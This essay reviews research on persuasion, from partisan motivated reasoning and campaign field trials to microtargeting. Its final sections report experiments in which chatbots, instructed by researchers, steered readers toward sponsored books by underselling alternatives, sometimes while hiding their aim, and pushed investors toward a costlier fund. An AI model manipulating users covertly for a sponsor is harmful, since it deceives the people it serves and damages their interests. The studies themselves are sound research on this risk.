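Even a reliable difference between the parties might not come from loyalty. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that Democrats and Republicans also start with different beliefs about the facts. People tend to check surprising results more carefully, and someone who has read for years that gun bans work has reason to be surprised by a table suggesting that they don't. Similarly, a scientist whose thermometer reads 300 degrees in a cool room will look for a fault in it. She behaves much like the numerate Republican who looks at the table again, though loyalty plays no part in her check.

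Participants had to interpret the numbers in the table about gun bans, not judge whether gun bans work, so anyone who answered from prior belief still made a mistake. But answering from prior belief is a different mistake from answering to protect one's group, and a persuader would need a different remedy for each. Good evidence from a trusted source might correct a mistaken belief about gun laws, but someone afraid of losing friends might ignore it. As with the weighted-average model of belief change, an experimenter who sees only the answers can't tell which mistake a participant made.

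Tappin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of political identity and prior beliefs by measuring what people already believed about each issue and adjusting for it. In three studies, political identity still had an effect, but it was no stronger among people who scored higher on tests of reasoning. Those people seemed to rely more on their prior beliefs, which may be what Kahan and colleagues had detected. Stagnaro and colleagues made a similar adjustment and found that the effect of identity fell only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. Unlike Tappin and colleagues, Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that numerate people relied more on their prior beliefs.

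Maguire and colleagues give an example of prior beliefs affecting reasoning without politics. One of their tables compared how often people with COVID-19 and people with seasonal flu had a dry cough. Whichever illness had the higher rate in the table, 86% of participants read it as showing that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19. Neither political party had a stake in the answer, but by October 2020 most people had probably heard that a dry cough was a COVID-19 symptom.

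Maguire and colleagues quote Kahan's reply that loyalty may be the reason for the prior beliefs. If a Republican's friends believe that gun bans fail, and he believes it because they do, then adjusting for his belief removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. This is a fair point about the statistics, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any influence of prior beliefs can then count as an influence of loyalty.

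An experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids much of this problem. It asked people factual questions, such as how the American murder rate changed while Barack Obama was president. People gave a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess, and judged whether the message was true or fake news.

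Someone who thinks that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely has no reason to trust one message more than the other, whatever they believed to begin with. So if Republicans find "higher" more credible and Democrats find "lower" more credible, their prior beliefs don't explain the difference. This bias appeared on most of the political topics in the experiment. Partisans therefore seem to favour welcome conclusions, at least a little, although this doesn't show that they do so for the sake of their friends.

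### Whether evidence backfires

None of this implies that people ignore unwelcome evidence, let alone that such evidence strengthens the belief it contradicts. The second idea, known as the backfire effect, became popular after *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In one of their experiments, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe the claim.

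Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They showed more than 10,000 people corrections of political claims on 52 issues where partisans might be expected to resist. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved toward the facts, even when the facts embarrassed a politician on their own side. Corrections may still backfire in particular cases, but that doesn't seem to be the normal response.

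The death penalty experiment of 1979 seems to conflict with this, since both camps said their views had become more extreme. But every student read both studies, so there was no control group, and the students judged for themselves how their views had changed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran a version that randomly assigned people to read only evidence for deterrence, only evidence against it, or neither. They ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, and found no backlash on any of the three topics.

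In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues more generally that when people who disagree receive the same information, their views move in the same direction by about the same amount. Suppose supporters of a gun ban rate it at 80 out of 100 on average, and opponents rate it at 20. If both groups read evidence that the ban works, their ratings might rise to 84 and 24. The gap is still 60 points, so it may look as though the evidence had no effect, even though both groups now rate the ban higher.

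Coppock accepts that people rate unwelcome evidence as weaker. They can dislike an article, complain about its methods and still move a little toward its conclusion. The experiments with chatbots and conspiracy theories, described in a later section, also suggest that unwelcome evidence can shift beliefs.

This may be compatible with the studies that used tables. A table of the numbers 223, 75, 107 and 21 is hard to interpret, so partisans can draw the wrong conclusion without noticing. Most persuasive messages state their conclusion, which makes them much harder to misread. Motivated reasoning may therefore matter more when people have to work out what the evidence shows than when someone tells them.

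The effects behind Coppock's claim are usually small, though, and they fade at least partly over the following days. Most importantly, the experiments mainly measure opinions about policies rather than party loyalty. A Republican whose score on gun control moves from 20 to 24 is still a Republican and will probably keep voting for Republican candidates.

### When a leader changes position

Coppock makes an exception for party cues, which are signals about where a party or its leader stands. Opposed groups may respond to the same cue in opposite ways because only one trusts the leader. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen described either a generous or a strict welfare policy to students. When he told them which party supported it, liberals and conservatives mostly followed their own party, even when it backed a policy they would normally reject. They didn't think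 the party's position had influenced them.

In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this with real statements by Donald Trump. He had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage, so they could truthfully attribute either to him. They told some participants that Trump supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative one, while a control group saw the policies without his name. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told was his. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. So were people who called themselves conservatives, even when that meant supporting a liberal policy.

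In this experiment, the policy opinions were weak and the loyalty was strong. Committed conservatives gave more liberal answers about the minimum wage because they were loyal to Trump or to the party, and the experiment gave them no reason to become less loyal. From those answers alone, it could look as if Trump had persuaded them to become more liberal. A large change in opinion is therefore poor evidence that loyalty has changed, and may even be a sign that loyalty is strong.

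Following a leader can be reasonable. A Republican who has never thought much about the minimum wage may reasonably assume that a politician he agrees with on other things has good reasons for his position. He is then treating the leader's view as evidence, much as he would a doctor's. Barber and Pope's design makes it hard to distinguish this from wanting to agree with the party. People with little political knowledge followed Trump more, which fits the first explanation quite well, since they have the most to learn from him. The finding about strong Republicans fits both explanations.

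An experiment by Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook (2014) suggests that partisans don't have to rely on party cues if they have a reason to think for themselves. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes the design. Participants received a prompt encouraging accuracy, a prompt encouraging them to take sides, or no prompt. They also read that an energy law had support from their own party, support from the other party, strong support from both or weak support from both, or they read nothing about endorsements. Bolsen and colleagues found that party endorsements had less influence on people who had been encouraged to be accurate. Weak support from members of both parties also reduced partisan reasoning, but strong support from both did not.

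Someone who wants to change what partisans think about an energy law can, for example, offer good evidence, an endorsement from a leader they trust, or a reason to consider the law on its merits. All of these can work on people who remain loyal to their party. An endorsement depends on that loyalty, so it would be an odd way to weaken it. A leader who told supporters to join the other party might persuade some of them, but others might stop trusting the leader.

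## Field trials of advertising for brands and campaigning for candidates

Participants in the razor and gun law experiments read the messages they were given and answered questions minutes later. Shoppers and voters can ignore a message, encounter competing messages, or forget what they saw before they buy or vote. Field trials measure the effects of advertising and campaigning under those conditions. These effects are usually small in both commerce and politics, so it is less obvious than it may seem that purchases are easier to change than votes.

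### Television advertising for 288 brands

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman estimated how much television advertising raised the sales of 288 established American brands of soft drinks and other packaged goods. They matched weekly sales at more than 12,000 stores with records of the adverts households in each area saw between 2010 and 2014.

Shapiro and colleagues mainly measure advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that results from a 1% increase in advertising. They include sales over the following year, because people may remember an advert the next time they shop. The average elasticity was 0.023 and the median was 0.014, which means that 10% more advertising raises the median brand's sales by about 0.14%.

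To see what 0.014 means in money, take a brand with the median sales in the sample, $341 million a year, and the median spending on television adverts, $10.5 million. Suppose it advertises 1% more:

Extra advertising: 1% of $10.5 million = $105,000

Extra sales: 0.014% of $341 million = about $47,700

Extra profit before paying for the adverts, at a 30% margin: about $14,300

The brand loses about $91,000. Doubling its advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. To break even, it would need an elasticity of about 0.10, roughly seven times the median.

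Shapiro and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of the brands lose money on their advertising in an average week. They estimate that about a third do better with their whole advertising schedule than they would with no advertising, though for most brands the estimates are too uncertain to tell. Two thirds of the brands' advertising elasticities were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates were even closer to zero among the brands with the most informative data, so noisy data can't fully explain the result.

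Companies tend to advertise when people are already keen to buy, which makes adverts look more effective than they are. A soup maker that advertises every winter would probably sell more soup in winter anyway. The researchers adjusted for the store, the season and national trends. They argue that the remaining differences in advertising are close to random, because firms buy most slots in bulk well ahead and can't time them precisely in each area. Without the adjustments, the median elasticity would have been 0.030, about twice the adjusted figure. Some managers may be overestimating their adverts' effect because they don't make such adjustments, and others may fear for their jobs if their adverts turn out to be unprofitable.

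These aren't randomised experiments, but in the 1980s researchers ran some by sending different adverts to different households through their cable connections. Leonard Lodish and colleagues reported in 1995 that the average elasticity for established products in those trials was 0.05. That is higher, but the brand in the example would still lose money on its extra advertising.

In *Repetitive Advertising and the Consumer* (1974), the marketing researcher Andrew Ehrenberg proposed a theory that would explain such small numbers. He argued that most people who buy packaged goods already have a handful of brands they are happy with and switch among them out of habit. In his view, advertising can make people aware of a new brand and nudge them to try it, but for a brand they already know, it mainly reinforces the habit of buying it so that they don't drift toward a competitor.

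If Ehrenberg is right, a familiar brand has little to gain from advertising more, but may still lose customers if it stops. The loss might be slow, and Shapiro and colleagues would miss any part of it that took more than a year. But low elasticities don't confirm his theory, since we would also see them if many of the adverts did nothing. Lodish and colleagues found considerably larger effects for new products, so we may learn little about the brands people buy every week from students' reactions to Edge, the invented razor.

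### Campaigning near a general election

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and adverts from American campaigns, and added nine studies of their own. Their best guess from the earlier experiments is that contact in the last two months before a general election changes the vote of about one person in 800, and they think those experiments allow for one in 175 at most.

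For the new studies, the researchers worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. The canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained how the candidates' records related to it. A control group had a doorstep conversation about something else, so the researchers could compare people who had all opened the door. They measured the results with surveys on many topics, which made it harder for voters to connect the questions with the visit.

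In the final two months of the 2016 campaign, the canvassers' conversations with voters had no detectable effect on average. The same organisation had raised support for a candidate by about 11 percentage points in a Philadelphia primary the year before, so the result wasn't simply due to poor canvassing. The vast majority of voters had no other visit from anyone trying to persuade them, so they hadn't grown tired of canvassers either.

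Timing seems to matter a lot. The next table shows three cases in which researchers tried the same kind of contact early and late in a campaign. The figures are percentage-point changes in support for the candidate, and only those in the first column are clearly different from zero.

| | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
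| **Letters, state legislature** | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| **Television adverts, governor** | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Doorstep visits, US Senate** | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

A campaign that surveyed voters only after its early visits would conclude that it had won over about 6% of them. The effect of the television adverts disappeared within a week.

Kalla and Broockman suggest that by election day, voters have usually heard the important arguments and know each candidate's party. In the weighted average from the first section, voters' existing views now have more weight, and the canvasser mostly repeats evidence that those views already include.

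The experiments compare voters who received an extra contact with voters who didn't, while everything else about the campaign stayed the same, so they don't show that campaigns are pointless. A candidate might win many votes by changing an unpopular position or getting better press coverage, and campaigns can get existing supporters to vote. However, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that research on campaigns tends to overstate their effects, partly because it studies single elements apart from everything else going on in a real election.

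### Adverts on television and social media

When Kalla and Broockman pooled the evidence, there were few good experiments on television and online adverts. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch campaign adverts or an advert for car insurance, and asked them about the candidates straight afterwards.

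The adverts moved opinions of the candidate they were about by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimated effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Coppock and colleagues also checked whether large effects were cancelling out in the average, for instance because an advert won over Democrats and repelled Republicans. They found little sign that effects differed between parties, states, stages of the campaign, or attack and promotional adverts.

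Campaigns also run their own experiments. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed a testing company's complete archive, which covered 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. The average advert moved voting intentions by a little over 2 percentage points in lower-level races in 2018, and by less than 1 point in the 2020 presidential race. Some adverts worked noticeably better than others, but common theories about what makes an advert persuasive were poor at predicting which ones would. Campaigns that can afford to test their adverts therefore have an advantage over those that have to guess.

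In all these tests people watched the advert because someone asked them to. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, instead removed adverts that people would otherwise have seen. The experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all the political adverts in some users' feeds with other adverts.

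The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political adverts a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on what people knew, whether they voted, how much they liked Donald Trump or how hostile they were to the other party. The content of the adverts may explain much of this. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw adverts for their own party, and nearly half of the adverts about the presidential race asked for money, while only about a quarter aimed to persuade.

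Another experiment from the same election did focus on persuasion. Aggarwal and colleagues studied an $8.9 million programme of social media adverts against Trump, which ran for eight months among 2 million voters whom the campaign considered persuadable. Turnout did not change on average, but it rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. Ballots are secret, so public records can't be used to count how many people switched sides. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided this problem by varying digital adverts between precincts and comparing the official vote counts, and they too found only a small effect.

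### Primaries, ballot measures and little-known facts

Canvassing and advertising have larger effects when voters have less information to guide their choice. In primaries, the candidates belong to the same party, and ballot measures have no candidates at all, so voters can't just follow the party label. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in both. The 11-point effect in Philadelphia was nearly three times the average for other primaries, so that average was around 4 percentage points. When the Philadelphia voters were surveyed again in the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was still 9 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

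In a smaller test in North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked about the presidential and Senate races and then handed out leaflets about two other races. The leaflets raised support for a state Supreme Court candidate, whose party was not on the ballot, by roughly 9 percentage points. For a candidate for governor, whose party was listed, the estimated effect was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

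Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found no such advantage for adverts in the primary season. But their adverts were about presidential candidates, most of whom were already famous, and even during the primaries they asked people how they would vote in the general election. Voters in a mayoral primary may never have heard of half the candidates. An advert's effect may depend on how much people already know, and in primaries they often know little.

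In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tested this idea more directly. During the 2020 presidential race, they showed 291 messages about the candidates to more than 100,000 people. Messages about Biden, whom voters knew less about, were more persuasive than messages about Trump. If people resisted only out of party loyalty, the candidates' familiarity shouldn't have mattered. The result fits the Bayesian model better, although loyalty may also play a part.

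Telling voters a single fact can sometimes change how they vote. In Oregon in 2008, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that had identified voters who supported abortion rights. The group wrote to tell them that the sitting Republican senator did not share their view, which many hadn't realised. In Kalla and Broockman's analysis, these letters moved votes by 3.9 percentage points, one of only two clear effects among the earlier experiments close to a general election. The approach is hard to scale up because the group first had to survey people to find out who cared about abortion, and most voters don't answer such surveys. It also requires an opponent with an unpopular position that people don't know about.

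### Whether purchases are easier to move than votes

Brand studies report percentage changes in sales and election studies report percentage points of voters, so comparing their results requires a conversion. Suppose a brand with 10% of the sales in its category doubles its advertising and its sales rise by 1%. Its share goes from 10% to 10.1%, which means one purchase in a thousand has switched to the brand. That is close to the one voter in 800 whom a campaign contact persuades near a general election.

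The amounts of exposure are very different, though. The median brand's adverts reach the average household about 18 times a year, so doubling them means about 18 more viewings, while the campaign figure is for a letter, a call or a visit. Per message, voters look at least as easy to influence as shoppers. But the comparison is rough, since a doorstep conversation requires far more attention than a television advert.

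The comparison looks different when measured by cost. In the worked example, $105,000 of advertising produced about $47,700 of sales, or $2.20 of advertising for each extra dollar of sales. If a packet costs $5, the brand pays about $11 to sell one more. For political adverts on television, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of $170 per vote from Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti. Their own results for Facebook are too imprecise to establish a cost per vote, as they are compatible with both no effect and as many as 30 net votes per $1,000, or about $33 each. Persuading someone to switch from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.

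So winning one more purchase costs much less than winning one more vote. But a vote counts for years, while a packet lasts perhaps a month. At $11 per purchase, winning a household's monthly purchases over a four-year presidential term would cost the brand $528, about three times the cost of winning one vote. This assumes that every purchase costs the brand the same amount to win, which would be wrong if the household formed a habit. Still, it's not clear that winning a shopper's long-term business is cheaper than winning a vote.

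An extra vote can also be worth much more to a campaign than an extra sale is to a brand. An extra packet at a 30% margin earns the brand $1.50. A campaign that expects to lose by 5,000 votes might gladly pay $850,000 for that many, if it could find enough voters at that price. Many of the votes behind the $170 figure may also come from mobilisation rather than from people changing their minds. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that adverts changed a party's share of the vote without changing total turnout, and they think the adverts mainly affected which party's supporters turned up.

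These field trials suggest that an advert's effect depends more on whether people already know the options than on whether the choice is commercial or political. A new razor and a little-known judge both have more to gain from an advert than Coca-Cola or Donald Trump. Party loyalty may still be harder to change than a taste in snacks, but the trials measure purchases and votes, and rarely either of those attitudes.

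### Matching adverts to personality

Even if the average advert does little, adverts matched to people's personalities might do more. Sandra Matz and colleagues tested this in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). They knew from earlier questionnaires which Facebook pages extraverts and introverts tended to like, and used those pages to aim cosmetics adverts at each group. The advert designed for extraverts showed a woman dancing and appealed to people who enjoy attention, while the quieter one designed for introverts implied that beauty needn't be loud.

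The adverts reached about 3.1 million women in the UK. Women who saw the advert that matched their predicted personality were about 50% more likely to buy something from the retailer than women who saw the mismatched one. However, the women made only 390 purchases in total, or about 12 per 100,000 women, so the 50% increase amounts to about 5 more purchases per 100,000.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not shown the two adverts at random to the women in each group. Facebook tries to show each advert to the users most likely to respond to it. Among the women classed as extraverts, for example, the lively advert may have gone to keener shoppers than the quiet one. Those shoppers might have bought more whichever advert they saw.

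Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Facebook would have had to find better customers both for the lively advert among extraverts and for the quiet advert among introverts. It could have done so, since it learns separately who responds to each advert, but nobody outside the company could check. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that matching helps to sell cosmetics, but weaker evidence than a randomised test would provide.

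By then, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had been claiming for some time that it could do the same for elections. It had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app that also collected data on quiz takers' friends. It advertised that it held thousands of pieces of data on every American adult. It worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential race, and after Trump won, many people believed it had found a way to manipulate voters through their personalities. Its executives conceded to *The New York Times* in 2017 that they hadn't used personality profiles in the Trump campaign.

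The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the company and reported her final conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. Her office found that the company had mostly used common techniques and widely available software, and had probably exaggerated how much data it held. Its models could predict some traits of the people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some of its staff doubted the methods. The Commissioner was examining how the company handled personal data, and didn't test whether its adverts changed votes. Her findings undermine the company's claims about its abilities, but don't show whether a more competent firm would have succeeded.

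In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political microtargeting, which means using data about each person to choose a message for them. They first tested a range of messages about an immigration bill and a universal basic income, and used machine learning to find which message suited which kind of person. Then they compared three strategies on new participants: showing a message chosen to fit the person, the message that had done best overall, or a random message.

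When all the messages were about the same policy, the tailored ones were on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and using more than one fact about each person didn't increase it. Someone's party or age, for instance, might be as useful as a long personality profile. A 70% improvement can also be small in absolute terms. If an untargeted message moved people by 2 points on a 100-point scale, the tailored one would move them by 3.4.

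Language models make it possible to write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a list. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tried this with 8,587 people in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages about political issues, some tailored to what each participant had said about their age, party and other characteristics. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but the personal data did not make them more so. A later section covers whether a chatbot that can respond to a person's objections does better.

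Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation had some success with a different kind of targeting. Early in the 2016 campaign, it ran experiments to see which groups of voters responded to its canvassers, then sent canvassers to similar people. In Ohio, this seems to have moved the presidential vote by about 3 percentage points among those they spoke to, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The estimate comes from comparing changes over time without random assignment, so it is less reliable than the experimental results. If it is right, finding out who can be persuaded may be more useful than fitting the message to their personality.

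### Conversations at the door

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who found that canvassing rarely changes votes, also found that it can reduce prejudice. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) evaluated deep canvassing, in which the canvasser spends most of the conversation asking questions and listening. Broockman and Kalla had good reason to be careful, because the year before they had helped expose unreliable data in a famous study of a similar method, which the journal *Science* retracted.

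In the experiment, 56 canvassers in Miami spoke to voters about a law that protected transgender people from discrimination. The canvassers asked voters for their opinions without judging them. They then invited voters to recall a time when others had treated them badly for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have had similar experiences. A control group talked about recycling. Across both groups, 501 voters took part.

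A conversation of about ten minutes warmed voters' feelings toward transgender people by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect was still present three months later. This change was larger than the average improvement in Americans' feelings toward gay people between 1998 and 2012. Voters also became more supportive of the law, even after seeing arguments against it.

Three later experiments with nearly 7,000 voters, published by Kalla and Broockman in 2020, suggest why the method works. Canvassers changed attitudes toward unauthorised immigrants or transgender people for at least four months when they exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, but had no detectable effect when they only presented arguments. Perhaps this is because people who don't have to defend themselves have less need to look for flaws in what they hear. The effects were smaller than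 in Miami, so the Miami result may be too optimistic.

Prejudice of this kind is usually stable, so these are some of the best examples of a lasting change in an entrenched attitude. But nobody asked the voters to leave their party. The method is also slow, because a canvasser has to find someone at home who is willing to talk, and a large share of the people who open the door are not.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

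Broockman and Kalla tried a much larger dose in September 2020. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and offered a random group of about 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, a more liberal one, for up to seven hours a week. They quizzed this group about the programmes to check that they were watching. Someone who watched the full amount for four weeks would have seen 28 hours of CNN and earned $420.

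The viewers learned things that Fox had covered less. For example, they were about 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that people could suffer from long COVID. They were also about 13 points less likely to agree that many more police officers would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Biden won. Some became more willing to say that Fox would not report it if Trump did something wrong. This is notable because a regular viewer who accepts it has a reason to trust the channel less in future.

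These viewers were mostly committed conservatives, so the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans simply reject unwelcome information. Their beliefs seem to have come partly from what they had been watching. But the change depended heavily on the payments. When the payments stopped, the viewers generally went back to Fox, and most of the effects had faded when the researchers surveyed them again about two months later.

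## A chatbot that steers book buyers

A shopping chatbot describes all the options, so a company that pays for its recommendations can make rival products look worse as well as its own look better, whereas an advert for one soft drink has little influence on what shoppers hear about the others. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much this changes what people choose. The effect was far larger than those in the field trials of advertising, but most of the readers in the experiment were willing to give up the book they had chosen in exchange for a dollar.

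### The experiment

The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the US who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The books cost $7.40 on average, and participants expected to receive the one they picked. The software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books it showed them, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

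About 400 people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue for them and put the sponsored book first among its suggestions. For one group, the chatbot described every book neutrally. For three other groups, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these groups got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label. For another, the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing. The third got no warning, and the chatbot had no instruction to hide its aim. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no clear differences between the models.

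| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search page** | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| **Neutral chatbot** | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| **Open persuasion** | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| **Persuasion with warning and label** | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| **Hidden persuasion** | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. So about one reader in three seems to have chosen a sponsored book because of what the chatbot wrote.

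By comparison, doubling a typical brand's television advertising switches about one purchase in a thousand. But most shoppers already know which soft drinks they like, while these readers may never have heard of many of the books. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up online, so no other source of information competed with the chatbot.

Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations to see how the chatbots persuaded people. With open persuasion, the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book highly, often linked it to the reader's tastes, and wrote about 67 more words on it than on each alternative. They discouraged people from choosing the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them so flatly that there seemed no reason to read them. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

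Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot undersold the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have used different ones on readers who were easier to persuade. But when the researchers told the chatbots to hide their aim, the chatbots mostly stopped describing the alternatives flatly, and their influence fell by about 20 percentage points.

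### Whether readers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Most of the low scores come from people who noticed nothing. Among those who noticed open persuasion, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

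With hidden persuasion, the share of people who reported bias was not clearly higher than on the search page. But those who reported it were much better at naming the right books, so at least some of them had noticed real bias.

The warning and label reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. That could be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a fall of about 15 points, so the result isn't enough to conclude that labels don't work. Oddly, only 39.9% of this group reported bias, although the researchers had told all of them that the chatbot would promote certain books. Some people may have overlooked the labels. Others may have thought that a labelled advert doesn't count as bias, in which case the figure understates how many people knew about the promotion.

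### A book or a dollar

The researchers then offered each participant $1 in place of the book. They chose $1 because nearly everyone in a pilot had taken $2. Afterwards they explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let people choose again.

| | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Search page** | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| **Neutral chatbot** | 30.3% | 27.0% |
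| **Open persuasion** | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| **Persuasion with warning and label** | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| **Hidden persuasion** | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences between groups in the first column could be due to chance. The persuasive chatbot strongly affected which book people chose, but had no detectable effect on whether they would give up a dollar for it. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that people who used a chatbot would be more likely to keep their book than people who used the search page.

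They still see this as a sign of "genuine conviction". If people had picked the sponsored book only to go along with the chatbot, they should have been quick to swap it for cash. Instead, they valued their choice at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion.

This is good evidence that the chatbot didn't push people into choices they immediately regretted. But "conviction" seems too strong a word when more than 60% of people in each persuasion group preferred a dollar to their book. A simpler explanation is that many of the books were close substitutes. Suppose a reader would pay 85 cents for one novel and 80 cents for another. If the chatbot makes the second novel seem worth 90 cents, she will switch to it but still take the dollar. The chatbot has to raise the second novel's value by just over 5 cents to change which one she picks, but by more than 20 cents to make her keep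 it.

The dollar test could easily miss a small increase like this. Judging by the pilot, about a third of participants valued their book at between $1 and $2. If valuations just below $1 are about as common as those just above it, making every book seem worth 10 cents more would raise the share who kept it by only 3 or 4 percentage points. The experiment was too small to distinguish that from chance. So the chatbots may have made people value the books slightly more, but probably not much more.

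The second column suggests that any increase was fragile. After the explanation, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups but by only 1.2 points in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance. With open persuasion, 26 people switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched the other way, which left the group almost level with the search group. Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the explanation, which makes sense if they liked it and didn't much mind why the chatbot had suggested it.

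People who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them.

It isn't clear whether these readers took the peripheral route, since a free product was enough to make students weigh arguments in the razor experiment. We also can't tell from this result how the chatbot would affect someone who already wanted a particular book. Salvi and colleagues note that they tested one kind of product in one session, and that a real advertiser could match sponsored books to each reader's tastes, which might make the chatbot more persuasive.

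### Choosing the worse fund

A reader steered toward a different novel may enjoy it just as much. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), by contrast, participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index, and one fund was always worse than the other. The researchers gave participants 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds. Participants decided how much to invest, then chose a fund.

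One fund charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3%. For someone who invests 100 units a round, these fees leave:

First fund: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18

Second fund: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

The second fund is therefore better for this investor. For someone who invests 45 units, the same calculation gives 39.13 for the first fund and 37.83 for the second, so the first is better. The index multiplies both amounts equally, so neither its performance nor the investor's risk tolerance affects the ranking.

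Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others first consulted either a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or a human adviser who earned a bonus if the investor chose a particular fund. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser to promote the better or the worse fund. The table shows how many of the advised investors chose the better one.

| | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
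|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| **Chatbot presented as the bank's** | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| **Untrained human adviser** | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| **Professional financial adviser** | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than untrained advisers. Their advantage over professionals was smaller and less certain, partly because only 200 investors spoke to a professional. Conversations with both humans and chatbots were short, and investors most often sent a single message.

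Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, and they followed its advice about as often as other investors. But they didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, so the disclosure gave them a reason to be wary but no way to correct for the bias. The labels in the book experiment did identify the promoted products, and they had no clear effect either.

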